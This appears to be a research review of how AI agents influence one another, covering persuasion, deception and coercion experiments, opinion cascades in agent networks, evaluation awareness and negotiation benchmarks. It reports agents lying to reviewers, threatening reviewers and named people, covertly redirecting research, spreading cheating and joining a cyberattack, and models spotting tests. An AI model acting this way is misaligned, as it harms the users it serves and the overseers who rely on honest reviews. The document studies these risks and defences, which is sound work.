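Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects both the influencer and the target. The influencer argued for wrong answers to exam questions that the target had first answered correctly. When the target could read the influencer's reasoning as well as its argument, it gave in more often, by 21 percentage points on average. When the target reasoned before answering, it gave in less often, by 3 points if the influencer's reasoning was hidden and by 10 if it was visible.

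The obvious explanation is that the influencer's reasoning contained good arguments. To check, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with other text of the same length:

| What the target saw besides the argument | Share of targets that gave in |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The influencer's reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler | 62.3% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |

Most of the gain therefore came from length or repetition. Content still had some effect, since swapping in another model's reasoning about the same question cut the rate to 32.4%. Laustsen and colleagues' results may reflect the same bias. GPT-OSS was a strong influencer on the sarcasm task, and its explanations averaged 23 words compared with Llama's 7, though they were also better argued. An evaluation that doesn't control for length may measure how much an influencer writes.

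Zhao and colleagues also found that weaker models gave in more easily. This seems to conflict with the finding that size doesn't matter, but they ranked models by mathematical ability, which isn't the same as size. A model that understands an exam question has a reason to keep its correct answer. This can explain only part of the difference, because weaker models also gave in more easily on matters of opinion. In both studies, the influencer's strength mattered less than the target's.

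#### Social rank

Teams of agents often have a coordinator that assigns work to subordinates. In the Science News article *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Burton (2026) reports that lower-status agents in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests. Some deference is useful, since a subordinate that disputed every assignment would get little done. But because of deference, a test between equals may underestimate what an influencer could do as a coordinator. Deference also gives an influencer a reason to claim a rank it doesn't have.

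#### What the target already believes

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared pushing a belief the target already cared about with pushing one it considered unimportant. Llama-3.1-8B played both influencer and target. As the target, it took on one of 3,309 personas, each based on a real respondent to an American social survey. The influencer found out what mattered to the persona, then spent 30 turns trying to make one of the persona's beliefs more extreme. In control runs, it discussed the same belief neutrally.

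Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war. They then calculated a difference in differences:

(important belief, pushed − important belief, control) − (unimportant belief, pushed − unimportant belief, control)

Suppose pushing raises the rating of an important belief by 1.0 point more than neutral discussion does, and the rating of an unimportant belief by 0.4 points more. The difference, 0.6 points, is the extra effect of starting from a belief the target already holds. Seckin and colleagues found a positive difference on all six measures. It was present early in the conversation and grew as the conversation went on. Beliefs related to the important one also became more extreme.

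Some of the gap may come from the topics rather than the target's prior commitment, because the unimportant beliefs included statements people are unlikely to fight over, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The target was also playing a person, and an agent that only books meetings may have no comparable convictions to intensify. The finding is more relevant to personal agents that copy their owners' opinions, since an influencer could learn those opinions and build on them.

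Peers may also have influenced agents outside the laboratory. In a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents reasoned that they should continue a cyberattack because their peers had already begun it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that this reasoning helped the behaviour spread. It also points out that the agents probably wouldn't have found the message board they shared unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' example may have served to justify what they were already doing, so the incident is weak evidence that peers can make a well-behaved agent misbehave.

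#### Offers of help

An influencer can also offer something in return for compliance. In a preliminary experiment by the AI Alignment Foundation, agents posted a secret token (a string of characters standing in for confidential information) in 2% of control runs and in 15% of runs where help came with conditions. The 13-point rise is an average across models, some of which were more susceptible than others.

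The outcome here is an action, so it is stronger evidence than a stance shift. Like a threat, a conditional offer gives the target a reason to comply that is unrelated to the request, but a target that refuses is no worse off. The offer could still be manipulation, since few owners would want their agent to trade a secret for help with a task.

Long social contact may also make agents less discreet. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, simulated a month on a social network with thousands of agents and found more privacy violations than in single-turn tests. Single-turn tests could therefore miss much of the risk.

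### From pairs to groups

In a group, a target that gives way can go on to influence others. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change in a network. After each round of messages, an agent's belief becomes:

new belief = s × initial belief + (1 − s) × [r × current belief + (1 − r) × average belief of its neighbours]

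Here s is the agent's attachment to its initial belief, and r is its reluctance to move from its current one. The average gives more weight to neighbours that the agent trusts more.

Suppose five assistants are choosing a day and hear only from a coordinator that always insists on Tuesday. Their belief in Tuesday starts at 0, and r is 0.5. If they have no attachment to their initial view (s = 0), their belief rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. The coordinator wins them over completely without a good argument, simply by not changing its position. If s is 0.2, the assistants' initial view keeps pulling them back, so their belief rises to 0.4, then 0.56, and levels off at about 0.67.

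Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on groups of language models. They gave one agent in a group of six a wrong answer and told it to keep defending that answer for ten rounds. The questions involved common sense or choosing the right software tool. They counted how many of the other agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one, using only questions that the group got right without the persistent agent. This built a baseline into the measure. The results, averaged over six models, depended heavily on where the persistent agent sat:

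| Position of the persistent agent | Share of other agents that switched |
|---|---|
| At the hub, where all messages pass through it | 0.65 |
| In a group where everyone talks to everyone | 0.33 |
| At the edge, talking only to the hub | 0.24 |

The same influencer can therefore look almost three times as capable in one position as in another. Adding agents generally helped, but it helped least when the persistent agent was at the hub. The model predicts this because agents that hear only from the hub don't benefit from additional agents they cannot hear.

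The model, when fitted to the first rounds of a discussion, also predicted the agents' beliefs in rounds 8 to 10. It accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation, depending on the language model and the task. Beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, and settled beliefs are easy to predict, so the ranking of the three positions is a better test of the theory. That ranking held across the language models.

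The persistent agent argues through the ordinary channels and doesn't change the other agents' instructions, as Abedini explains in idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026). A filter for prompt injection could therefore miss this agent.

Influence can also travel through agents that nobody told to persuade. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulated runs in which networks of 18 to 42 agents posted, commented and reposted about a policy statement for ten rounds. Some runs had one persuader and others had two on opposite sides. In the runs with two, hearing directly from a persuader was associated with a cumulative shift of roughly 0.16 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Messages from the opposing persuader that other agents passed on were associated with a further shift of 0.02 to 0.05. These associations don't establish causation,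 because the researchers didn't randomly assign which messages each agent saw. Agents may also change the messages they relay. Zhao and colleagues found that agents in the middle of a chain sometimes strengthened an influence and sometimes weakened it.

With one persuader, agents generally moved away from the view their underlying model gives when asked in isolation and towards the persuader's view. With a second, opposing persuader, they ended much closer to the model's own view. A score from a test without opposition may therefore overstate how much an influencer could sway agents when others argue back. However, the experiment did not include a network without a persuader, so some of the movement in the one-persuader runs may have come from the discussion itself.

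The agents rarely said that they had changed their minds. They openly reversed their position in only 0.18% of messages and softened it in about 12%, but their answers to the hidden questions showed far more change, most of which someone reading only the posts would miss.

### Groups that converge on their own

A group can reach a shared opinion without anyone steering it. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, agents with no attachment to their initial views always end up agreeing if they are all connected. If they also give one another's opinions equal weight, they settle on the average of their starting opinions, which may be a sensible compromise.

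Language models don't simply average one another's opinions. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) describes a built-in bias that pushes agents in one direction regardless of their initial opinions. Suppose every agent starts at 0.50 and reads each message as slightly more favourable than it is, which raises its opinion by 0.02 per round. After 20 rounds the whole group is at 0.90, although no agent tried to produce that result and no single step looked suspicious. If each agent gives its initial opinion a weight of 0.2 in every round, the drift stops at 0.58.

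*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports this pattern with real models. Groups of easily swayed agents turned small distortions into a confident but wrong consensus, while agents that held on to their first opinions drifted much less. The distortions differed between models. GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, Llama shifted them all downwards, and Claude exaggerated mainly the negative ones.

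Researchers have to separate this drift from the influencer's effect, as they do with a single target. The baseline is the same group talking for the same number of rounds without the influencer.

Behaviour can spread in a similar way. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and cheating suddenly spread through the group. Other agents tried to stop the cheats but lacked the tools.

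### Why a target should sometimes yield

A target that never gives way resists manipulation, but it also keeps its mistakes. If Ben's assistant has misread his calendar, another agent may be the first to notice, but an assistant that ignores other agents will still book the wrong day. Abedini and colleagues found the same problem in groups, where making agents more stubborn protects them from a persistent liar but also stops them from reaching legitimate agreement.

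Giving way can improve accuracy. In Laustsen and colleagues' experiment, seeing another model's answer helped most on the sarcasm task, where the models' first answers were often little more than a default. It generally made results worse on the easier task of judging sentiment. Two different models also did better together than two copies of the same model, perhaps because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

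A fair test of a target therefore needs both good and bad advice. One simple measure is the share of wrong answers the target gives up when the influencer is right, minus the share of correct answers it gives up when the influencer is wrong. A target that always or never gives up its answers scores zero. On the exam questions described earlier, GPT-4o gave up 85% of its wrong answers and about half of its correct ones, for a score of around 35 points.

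To improve that score, a target has to yield selectively. In the Adversarial Resource Extraction Game, targets that asked for proof, such as a fundraiser's credentials, tended to keep more of their money, while flat refusals were associated with slightly worse results. This is only a correlation, and targets may have refused most often when they were already under pressure. But asking for proof has a clear advantage over refusing, because an honest influencer can provide it.

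Abedini and colleagues tested trust scores as a defence. The system's owner scored each agent on ten practice questions and told the others to weigh its messages accordingly. With Qwen3-235B, this cut the persistent agent's success rate from 0.22 to 0.03. When the persistent agent answered the practice questions correctly and started lying afterwards, its success rate rose to 0.61, far above the 0.22 with no defence. Rechecking every agent on a random fifth of the later questions lowered it to 0.08. With GPT-5 mini, the same rechecking left it at 0.35, still above the 0.19 without trust scores.

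## Persuasion, deception and coercion compared in one experiment

Most tests of influence between models cover only persuasion, and the target usually loses nothing by changing its answer. Smith and colleagues tried persuasion, deception and coercion on the same targets in the same settings, and measured what the targets did. The targets approved or rejected work, booked meetings and chose what to research.

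### The five settings

In three of the settings, the influencer submits work that a careful reviewer would reject, and the target is the reviewer.

The data-protection review takes place at a fictional consulting firm. The influencer proposes a new software feature, and the reviewer checks it against a policy of about 450 lines based on the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Each of the three proposals contains at least one violation serious enough to block it.

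In the code review, the influencer submits a program with a subtle flaw. One program generates login tokens that an attacker could partly predict, and the other sometimes gets an invoice wrong by a cent. Both pass the standard tests, but the reviewer can also run security tests that expose the flaw.

In the methodology review, the influencer submits a report on impulsiveness in dogs. The scientists had preregistered their analysis plan. The report replaces one of the planned analyses with a result published elsewhere and states that nothing departed from the plan. The reviewer can find the discrepancy by comparing the report with the plan.

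The other two settings involve peers. The scheduling task is much like the one Ana's and Ben's assistants face. Each assistant sees only its own user's calendar, which has eight one-hour slots. Each user's preferred slot clashes with one of the other user's bookings, and exactly one slot is acceptable to both.

In the automated research setting, two agents study how a weaker AI model can help train a stronger one. They share files and a forum. The influencer's hidden objective is to draw the target away from its assigned line of research, using only forum posts and the results it chooses to share.

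To check that the data-protection setting was realistic, Smith and colleagues consulted six people who work in product management, operations or policy. These people recognised the pressure on the reviewer, but doubted that anyone would knowingly submit a non-compliant feature. None of their organisations had automated the review itself.

### Instructions, turn limits and models

In a baseline review, the influencer presents the work neutrally and accepts the reviewer's decision. In the other runs, it is told to get the work approved through persuasion, deception or coercion. An influencer told to persuade must not invent facts, while one told to deceive may say whatever helps. An influencer told to coerce gets extra tools that let it file a report against the reviewer or put a named person's job or career at risk. The reviewer sees an alert when the influencer files a report against it,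 so the threats are credible.

A review lasts at most eight turns, or four messages from each side. A baseline review ends at the reviewer's first decision. An influenced review ends early only if the reviewer approves, so a rejected influencer can keep trying. The limit is 12 turns in the scheduling setting and 16 working sessions in the research setting.

Six models played the influencer in the reviews and in scheduling: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The targets were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemma 4 31B, which makes 18 pairs. The research setting used an overlapping set of eight influencers and three targets. For each pair, Smith and colleagues aimed for 100 runs of every review scenario under every instruction. The reviews and scheduling together produced more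 than 52,000 usable conversations, and the research setting added 5,787 runs.

### From approval rates to an effect

For each pair of models in each setting, Smith and colleagues fit a regression:

y = β₀ + τT + α + ε

- y is the outcome of one run: 1 if the reviewer approves and 0 if it does not.
- T is 1 if the influencer had an instruction to influence the target and 0 in a baseline run.
- β₀ is the baseline approval rate in a reference scenario.
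- α adjusts for the scenario, since some proposals are easier to approve than others. It drops out where a setting has only one scenario.
- ε is the variation between runs that the other terms leave unexplained.
- τ is the effect of interest, the change in the approval rate that goes with the instruction.

Suppose that in a single scenario, the reviewer approves 5 of 100 baseline runs and 36 of 100 influenced runs. Then β₀ is 0.05 and τ is 0.36 − 0.05 = 0.31, or 31 percentage points.

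Another 200 runs would give a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary:

standard error = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 100) ≈ 0.053

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 21 to 41 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The two groups have separate terms under the square root because an approval rate near 5% varies less between samples than one near 36%. The study's robust standard errors also allow for this difference.

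The experiment was planned around 216 tests of single pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, about 11 of them would appear significant by chance even if no influencer had any effect. Smith and colleagues therefore divided the threshold by the number of tests. The 31-point effect in the example is almost six standard errors from zero and would easily meet this stricter threshold.

A single regression combines all 18 pairs and all three reviews to estimate an overall effect for each form of influence. It adjusts for each pair separately, so that a lenient reviewer doesn't make the influencers paired with it look skilful.

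### Attempts and instructions

Some influencers refuse their instructions or break the rules. Smith and colleagues therefore report two estimates.

The researchers measured the effect of the instruction by comparing all the runs in which the influencer had it, including refusals and half-hearted efforts, with the baseline runs. They decided which runs got the instruction, so the models' behaviour could not bias the comparison.

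The effect among genuine attempts leaves out influenced runs in which the influencer didn't use the assigned method or broke a rule. For example, a persuasion run is excluded if it contains a false claim, and a deception run is kept only if the influencer made a false claim and later acknowledged it. This estimate is closer to what most people mean by ability, but it can mislead because the influencer's behaviour determines which runs are kept. If an influencer makes threats only after a rejection, the runs with threats will be those where the reviewer was hardest to win over. The filter kept 37% of persuasion runs, 58% of deception runs and 20% of coercion runs.

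Language models did the sorting. They agreed with human annotators on 75% of questions such as whether the influencer had made a threat, while two humans agreed with each other on 68%. The experiment recorded the reviewer's decisions directly, so sorting errors cannot affect the estimated effect of the instruction on approvals.

A third estimate, the complier average causal effect, avoids the selection problem by using every run. A complier is a run in which the influencer makes an attempt if told to and doesn't otherwise. The calculation for a single pair is:

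complier effect = effect of the instruction ÷ rise in the attempt rate

Suppose the influencer in the example above makes an attempt in 62 of the 100 influenced runs and in none of the baseline runs. If the instruction matters only because it leads to attempts, all 31 extra approvals must come from those 62 runs. The complier effect is then 31 ÷ 62, or 50 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that the instruction never stops an influencer from making an attempt it would otherwise have made, which seems reasonable because attempts were rare at baseline. It also assumes that the instruction affects approval only through attempts, but the data partly contradict this. Runs with an instruction but no recorded attempt still had a higher approval rate than baseline runs, by 18 points for deception and 6 for coercion. The calculation attributes these extra approvals to the attempts, so its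 estimate is too high. Under one definition of an attempt, it put the effect of deception for one pair at 116 points, above the possible maximum of 100. Smith and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of the effect remains if the instruction itself caused the extra approvals.

### Results in the three reviews

Reviewers approved about 8% of the flawed work at baseline. The figures below are percentage-point changes in that rate, averaged over all pairs and all three reviews.

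| | Effect of the instruction | Effect among attempts | Complier effect | Complier effect, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | +18.9 | +17.7 | +20.4 | about +20 |
| Deception | +31.2 | +35.5 | +41.7 | about +36 |
| Coercion | +5.7 | +15.0 | +9.5 | about +6 |

Deception has the largest effect and coercion the smallest by every estimate, but the size of coercion's effect depends heavily on the method. Among attempts, coercion looks almost as effective as persuasion, whereas its adjusted complier effect is less than a third as large. The lower figure is more credible because the higher one is based on a selected fifth of the runs.

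The effects also varied by setting. An instruction to persuade raised approvals by 27 points in the code review, 16 in the data-protection review and 10 in the methodology review. An instruction to deceive raised them by 31, 37 and 14 points, respectively. An instruction to coerce raised them by 14 points in the code review and 9 in the methodology review, but had no detectable effect in the data-protection review.

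Coercion had its largest effect on the code reviewer, even though under its policy urgency and business pressure have no bearing on how serious a flaw is. If the threats themselves caused the effect, one would expect the reviewer in the data-protection setting to be the easiest to intimidate, because its instructions leave it the most room for judgement.

### Scheduling and failed deals

In scheduling, the influencer scores 1 for its user's preferred slot, 0.5 for another acceptable slot, and 0 for a slot that clashes with a booking or for no meeting.

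| Instruction | Preferred slot | Acceptable slot | No deal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deception | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

At baseline, the assistants almost always reached the compromise. Persuasion won the preferred slot far more often, but about a third of the negotiations failed, which left both users worse off than the compromise would have. The gains and losses offset each other, so the average score didn't change even though outcomes became much more extreme.

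Deception did much better because fewer negotiations broke down. A target that accepts a false claim about the calendar of the influencer's user has a reason to give way, whereas one that meets only insistence may hold out for a compromise. Giving way harms the target's own user, because the influencer's preferred slot always clashes with one of that user's bookings.

Many of the negotiations failed because the influencer wouldn't give up its preferred slot. Its instructions told it to hold that slot, and it was still doing so at the end of all 2,062 failed negotiations. Neither side was told the turn limit, so the influencer couldn't plan to concede on the last turn. Against persuasion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered a slot acceptable to both users in 94% of runs, but 62% of its runs still ended without a deal. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma accepted the influencer's slot more often.

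The coercion results are not comparable with the others because these runs were mistakenly limited to 8 turns instead of 12. About half of them reached the limit, including every run that failed to produce a deal, so some of those might have ended in agreement with more turns. Smith and colleagues treat the coercion effect in scheduling as a minimum.

### Redirected research

The research setting tested only persuasion. A language model read the target's whole record and scored, from 0 to 1, how far the target's final direction had moved towards the influencer's. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a redirection. At baseline, the influencer worked honestly on its own topic, and redirections were rare.

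A hidden instruction to redirect the target raised the rate by 21 percentage points, averaged over runs where the influencer had only the goal and an equal number where it also had a list of tactics.

The effect depended heavily on which model was the influencer. The redirection rate rose 62 percentage points above baseline when Claude Sonnet 4.6 influenced a copy of itself, and 67 points when Claude Opus 4.7 influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 and several smaller models had little or no effect. The limit of 16 sessions may also lower the figure. In a small pilot with one pair, the redirection rate was 20% with eight sessions and 64% with 16, and all three runs with 64 sessions ended in redirection.

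False claims were rare in this setting, so it provides better evidence for persuasion without lies than the reviews do. A rule against false statements would not have stopped the influencer, but its behavior still counts as manipulation because it concealed its purpose and the people running the project would have objected.

### Refusals and threats

The models differed sharply in what they would agree to do. The table covers the three reviews.

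| Influencer | Refused to persuade | Refused to deceive | Refused to coerce | Made a threat when told to coerce | Won approval when told to coerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 69% | 95% | under 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 1% | 26% | under 1% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 71% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 3% | 3% | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4% | 1% | 1% | 98% | 18% |
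| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 100% | 12% |

These refusal rates are upper limits, since human annotators confirmed only 43% of the refusals that the grading model flagged. Refusal also depended on the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to deceive in 69% of reviews but never in scheduling, perhaps because the stakes looked lower there.

Claude Opus 4.6 refused to coerce in about a quarter of its runs and almost never made a threat in the rest. It won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which threatened in nearly every run, and more often than Gemini or Grok. This suggests that threats were not effective.

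In 64% to 91% of their coercion runs, Kimi, Gemini and Grok also used a tool that increased the risk of harm to a named person in the scenario.

Reviewers usually recognised threats as coercion. When they rejected the work after a threat, they named the coercion in 80% of cases and stated in 77% that it had no bearing on their assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both almost every time. GPT-5.4 mini named the coercion in 60% of its rejections and stated in 53% that it had no bearing.

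Reviewers approved the work in 943 runs that included a threat. In their approval messages, 71 sentences mentioned the threats or their consequences, but none gave them as a reason to approve. Almost all of these approvals came either at the first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case. Smith and colleagues offer two readings. The arguments alone may have persuaded the reviewers, or they may have given reviewers who were yielding to the threats a respectable way to concede, as often happens between people and between states. The reviewers' stated reasons can't show which reading is right, because a model that gave in to a threat might not say so. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded without threats, which favours the first reading.

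These influencers all acted on instructions, so the results don't show how often a model would threaten another unprompted. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* introduces Manager Coercion Bench, which tests this by observing how AI managers treat subordinates that don't comply.

### Testing the conclusions

#### Extra chances to approve

An influenced review could continue for four rounds, while a baseline review stopped at the first decision, so repetition alone could raise the approval rate. If a reviewer approved 8% of the time and made four independent decisions, it would approve at least once in 28% of runs, a 20-point gain as large as the whole effect of persuasion.

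Independent decisions are unlikely, though, since a reviewer can see that it has just rejected the same work. The coercion runs give a better idea of the effect of extra turns. They had as many turns as the persuasion runs, but the instruction to coerce raised approvals by less than 6 points overall and not at all in the data-protection review. The coercion runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 are close to a baseline with extra turns, because the model refused to coerce in 95% of them. Reviewers approved the work in 4% of these runs, compared with about 7% of that model's baseline runs. The comparison is imperfect because a threat can make a reviewer less willing to approve, and an influencer that refuses to coerce may admit that the work is flawed. But it suggests that extra turns explain only a small part of the persuasion and deception effects.

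Smith and colleagues acknowledge that both of their main estimates include the effect of the extra opportunities, and they break the results down by turn. At the reviewer's first reply, when both groups had had one chance, persuasion had raised approvals by 1.5 points and deception by 5. Most of the effect came in later turns, which is consistent with either explanation because those turns give the influencer more time to argue and the reviewer more chances to approve. A baseline in which the influencer neutrally resubmits the work for all eight turns would separate the two explanations.

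#### False claims in the persuasion runs

Although the persuasion instruction forbade making things up, 57% of the persuasion runs in the reviews contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% at baseline. The runs with false claims produced 62% of the approvals. The 19-point effect is therefore the effect of telling a model to persuade, and much of it may come from lies or mistakes. Influencers later acknowledged only about a third of these false claims. The rest may have been honest errors or lies they didn't admit.

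Smith and colleagues reply that the estimate among genuine attempts excludes every run with a false claim and is still about 18 points. This is reassuring, but the remaining runs are a selected minority. GPT-5.4 is a useful check because it made false claims in only 13% of its persuasion runs. It won approval without a detected false claim in about 24% of all its runs, compared with 8% approval in its baseline runs. Some of that gain may come from the extra turns, but persuasion seems to work without lies.

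The grader made errors in both directions when identifying false claims. An audit of 104 conversations found that 23% of its flags were wrong, and the researchers removed the main kinds of error before their analysis. But the grader counts a claim as false only if the scenario's documents contradict it, so it misses inventions that nobody can check. Of 30 sampled code-review approvals from deception runs where the grader had found no false claim, 24 relied at least partly on a statement that no document covered. The true rate of fabrication is therefore higher than the reported rate, probably for persuasion as well.

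The results also don't clearly separate deception from the other forms. In the code review, deception runs that included a false claim ended in approval 48% of the time, compared with 44% for those without one. In the data-protection review, the rates were 48% and 16%. The influencers chose when to lie, so neither difference isolates the effect of lying.

#### Refusals and unrealistic power

The estimates based on attempts are supposed to correct for refusals, but they can't do so for coercion by the Claude models, which made almost no threats. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence of how well those models could coerce if further training removed their reluctance.

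The influencers that used coercion had more power than they would usually have in practice. An agent that submits work for review cannot normally damage the reviewer's record, and Smith and colleagues concede that giving it that power assumes a badly designed review process. They wanted to measure how well a model uses leverage it already has, and did not test whether it could obtain leverage.

The reviewers, on the other hand, ran with reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to sway. In the exam-question experiment described earlier, targets that reasoned before answering gave in somewhat less often. A company that lets its reviewer reason may see smaller effects.

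#### Awareness of being tested

The models may also have recognised that they were in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use by asking each to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

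All 12 models did far better than guessing, with scores from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. It and three other models in the comparison were among the six influencers in the review experiment. Newer models from the same company generally scored higher. These scores measure what models can do when asked, so they don't show whether an influencer in the middle of a review would consider if the situation was real.

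The effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour is less certain. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more often and got inflated safety scores. In other experiments, when researchers changed the internal signals linked to this awareness, the models' compliance with harmful requests also changed. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which mentioning the test made little difference to how reasoning models behaved. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

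A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching the transcripts for remarks about a test would not be enough to detect this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal signals of each of the six models examined.

Smith and colleagues gave the agents neutral job titles but did not otherwise control for awareness of being tested. They point out that this awareness could make the measured effects larger or smaller than those in real use. An influencer that suspects a test may behave more cautiously because of its safety training, or less cautiously because nobody will get hurt. Reviewers that suspect a test may check the work more carefully, or approve it because nothing is at stake.

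#### Differences between pairs

The pooled averages hide large differences between pairs, and no influencer was the strongest everywhere. In the data-protection review, an instruction to deceive raised Gemini's success by 85 points against Gemma and lowered it by 10 points against Claude Sonnet 4.6. When told to persuade, Claude Opus 4.6 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's approval rate by 57 points in the code review but had no effect on it in the methodology review.

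Averaging the published results for each target gives these effects of the instruction to deceive, in percentage points:

| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as reviewer | Gemma 4 31B as reviewer | GPT-5.4 mini as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-protection review | −2 | +53 | +60 |
| Code review | +30 | +41 | +23 |
| Methodology review | +12 | +20 | +10 |

The overall figure of 31 points depends on this choice of reviewers, two of which are fairly small models. With three reviewers like Claude Sonnet 4.6, it would have been much lower. Resistance also does not carry over from one task to another. GPT-5.4 mini was the easiest reviewer to deceive about data protection and the hardest to deceive about code.

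Smith and colleagues accept that results for single pairs are imprecise. With 100 runs per scenario, the experiment is likely to detect an effect in a single pair only if it is at least roughly 13 to 25 points, while the pooled estimates can detect effects of 2 or 3 points. Because results vary, they argue that a test should closely resemble the intended use, including the models the agent is likely to meet. A company that had tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on data-protection reviews would have concluded that deception didn't work on it, and might then have trusted it to review code.

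## Negotiation between agents

When two agents bargain over a price, each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer, so researchers can use the final price to measure how well each agent did. But the price doesn't show how an agent got its result. An agent selling an old desk might get more for it by waiting patiently or by inventing a rival buyer, and both methods could lead to the same price.

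### Reservation price and surplus

A seller's reservation price is the least the seller would accept, and a buyer's is the most the buyer would pay. The gap between them is the surplus, which the negotiation divides. Suppose Ana would sell the desk for $40, Ben would pay up to $100, and neither assistant knows the other side's limit. The surplus is $60, and the price determines each side's share of it:

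seller's share = (price − seller's minimum) ÷ (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

buyer's share = (buyer's maximum − price) ÷ (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

If the assistants agree on $85, Ana's share of the surplus is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%, and Ben's is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. At $70 they would split it equally. At $105 Ben would be worse off than if he had bought nothing. If Ana wanted at least $110, no price would suit both of them, so the best outcome would be no sale.

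Influence is again the change from a baseline. If Ana's assistant gets $70 without instructions to bargain hard and $85 with them, the instructions raised its share by 25 percentage points.

### Why closing deals is not enough

An agent can close every deal by accepting every offer, so deal rate alone doesn't show how well it negotiates. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, a benchmark that separates closing deals from getting good terms. Each agent bargains with a scripted counterpart that has a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Thirteen language-model agents and three simple programs that conceded at fixed rates faced the same 1,800 negotiations. The frontier models closed nearly every deal that could benefit both sides but took different shares of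 the surplus.

The benchmark's main score multiplies the two:

average surplus taken = share of possible deals closed × average share of surplus in those deals

Suppose agent A closes 98% of the possible deals and keeps 30% of the surplus in them, while agent B closes 90% and keeps 60%. A closes more deals but takes only 29% of the available surplus, while B takes 54%. Zhang and colleagues separately count agreements reached when no price suits both sides, because any such agreement is a mistake.

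Researchers find out why an agent falls short by giving it more information and measuring how much its results improve. Suppose an agent earns $30 on average without help. It earns $33 when it is also given the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterpart's hidden traits, and $38 when it is given the traits themselves. The best possible strategy against this counterpart earns $50. Poor inference therefore costs the agent $3, unavoidable uncertainty costs $5, and failure to act well on what it knows costs the remaining $12.

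In TERMS-Bench, every agent faces the same scripted opponent, which makes comparisons fair. But a script doesn't have a language model's weaknesses, so the benchmark is a better measure of bargaining skill than of the ability to manipulate another model.

Buyers also care about more than price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) introduces AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets that include monopolies, instalment plans and sellers with bad reputations. A buyer's score combines its share of the surplus, how far it lowered the price from the seller's opening figure, and how closely the goods it bought match the ones it wanted. Oh and colleagues weighted these three parts to fit the judgements of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. Here too, the share of deals closed was a poor guide to performance. Of two models from 2024,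 Gemini 1.5 Pro closed slightly fewer deals than GPT-4o (80% against 84%) but had the higher average score (1.38 against 1.25).

The part of the score that rewards bringing the price down can be misleading. It divides the fall in price by the gap between the opening price and the seller's cost. Suppose that cost is $40. If Ana's assistant opens at $120 and settles at $85, Ben's assistant scores 35 ÷ 80, or 0.44. If Ana's assistant opens at $200 and settles at the same $85, Ben's assistant scores 115 ÷ 160, or 0.72, although Ben is no better off.

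Eight of the nine markets let either side misrepresent facts such as a product's quality. But the score depends only on prices and goods, so a buyer that lied to get a deal scores the same as one that got the same deal honestly.

### Knowing what the other side wants

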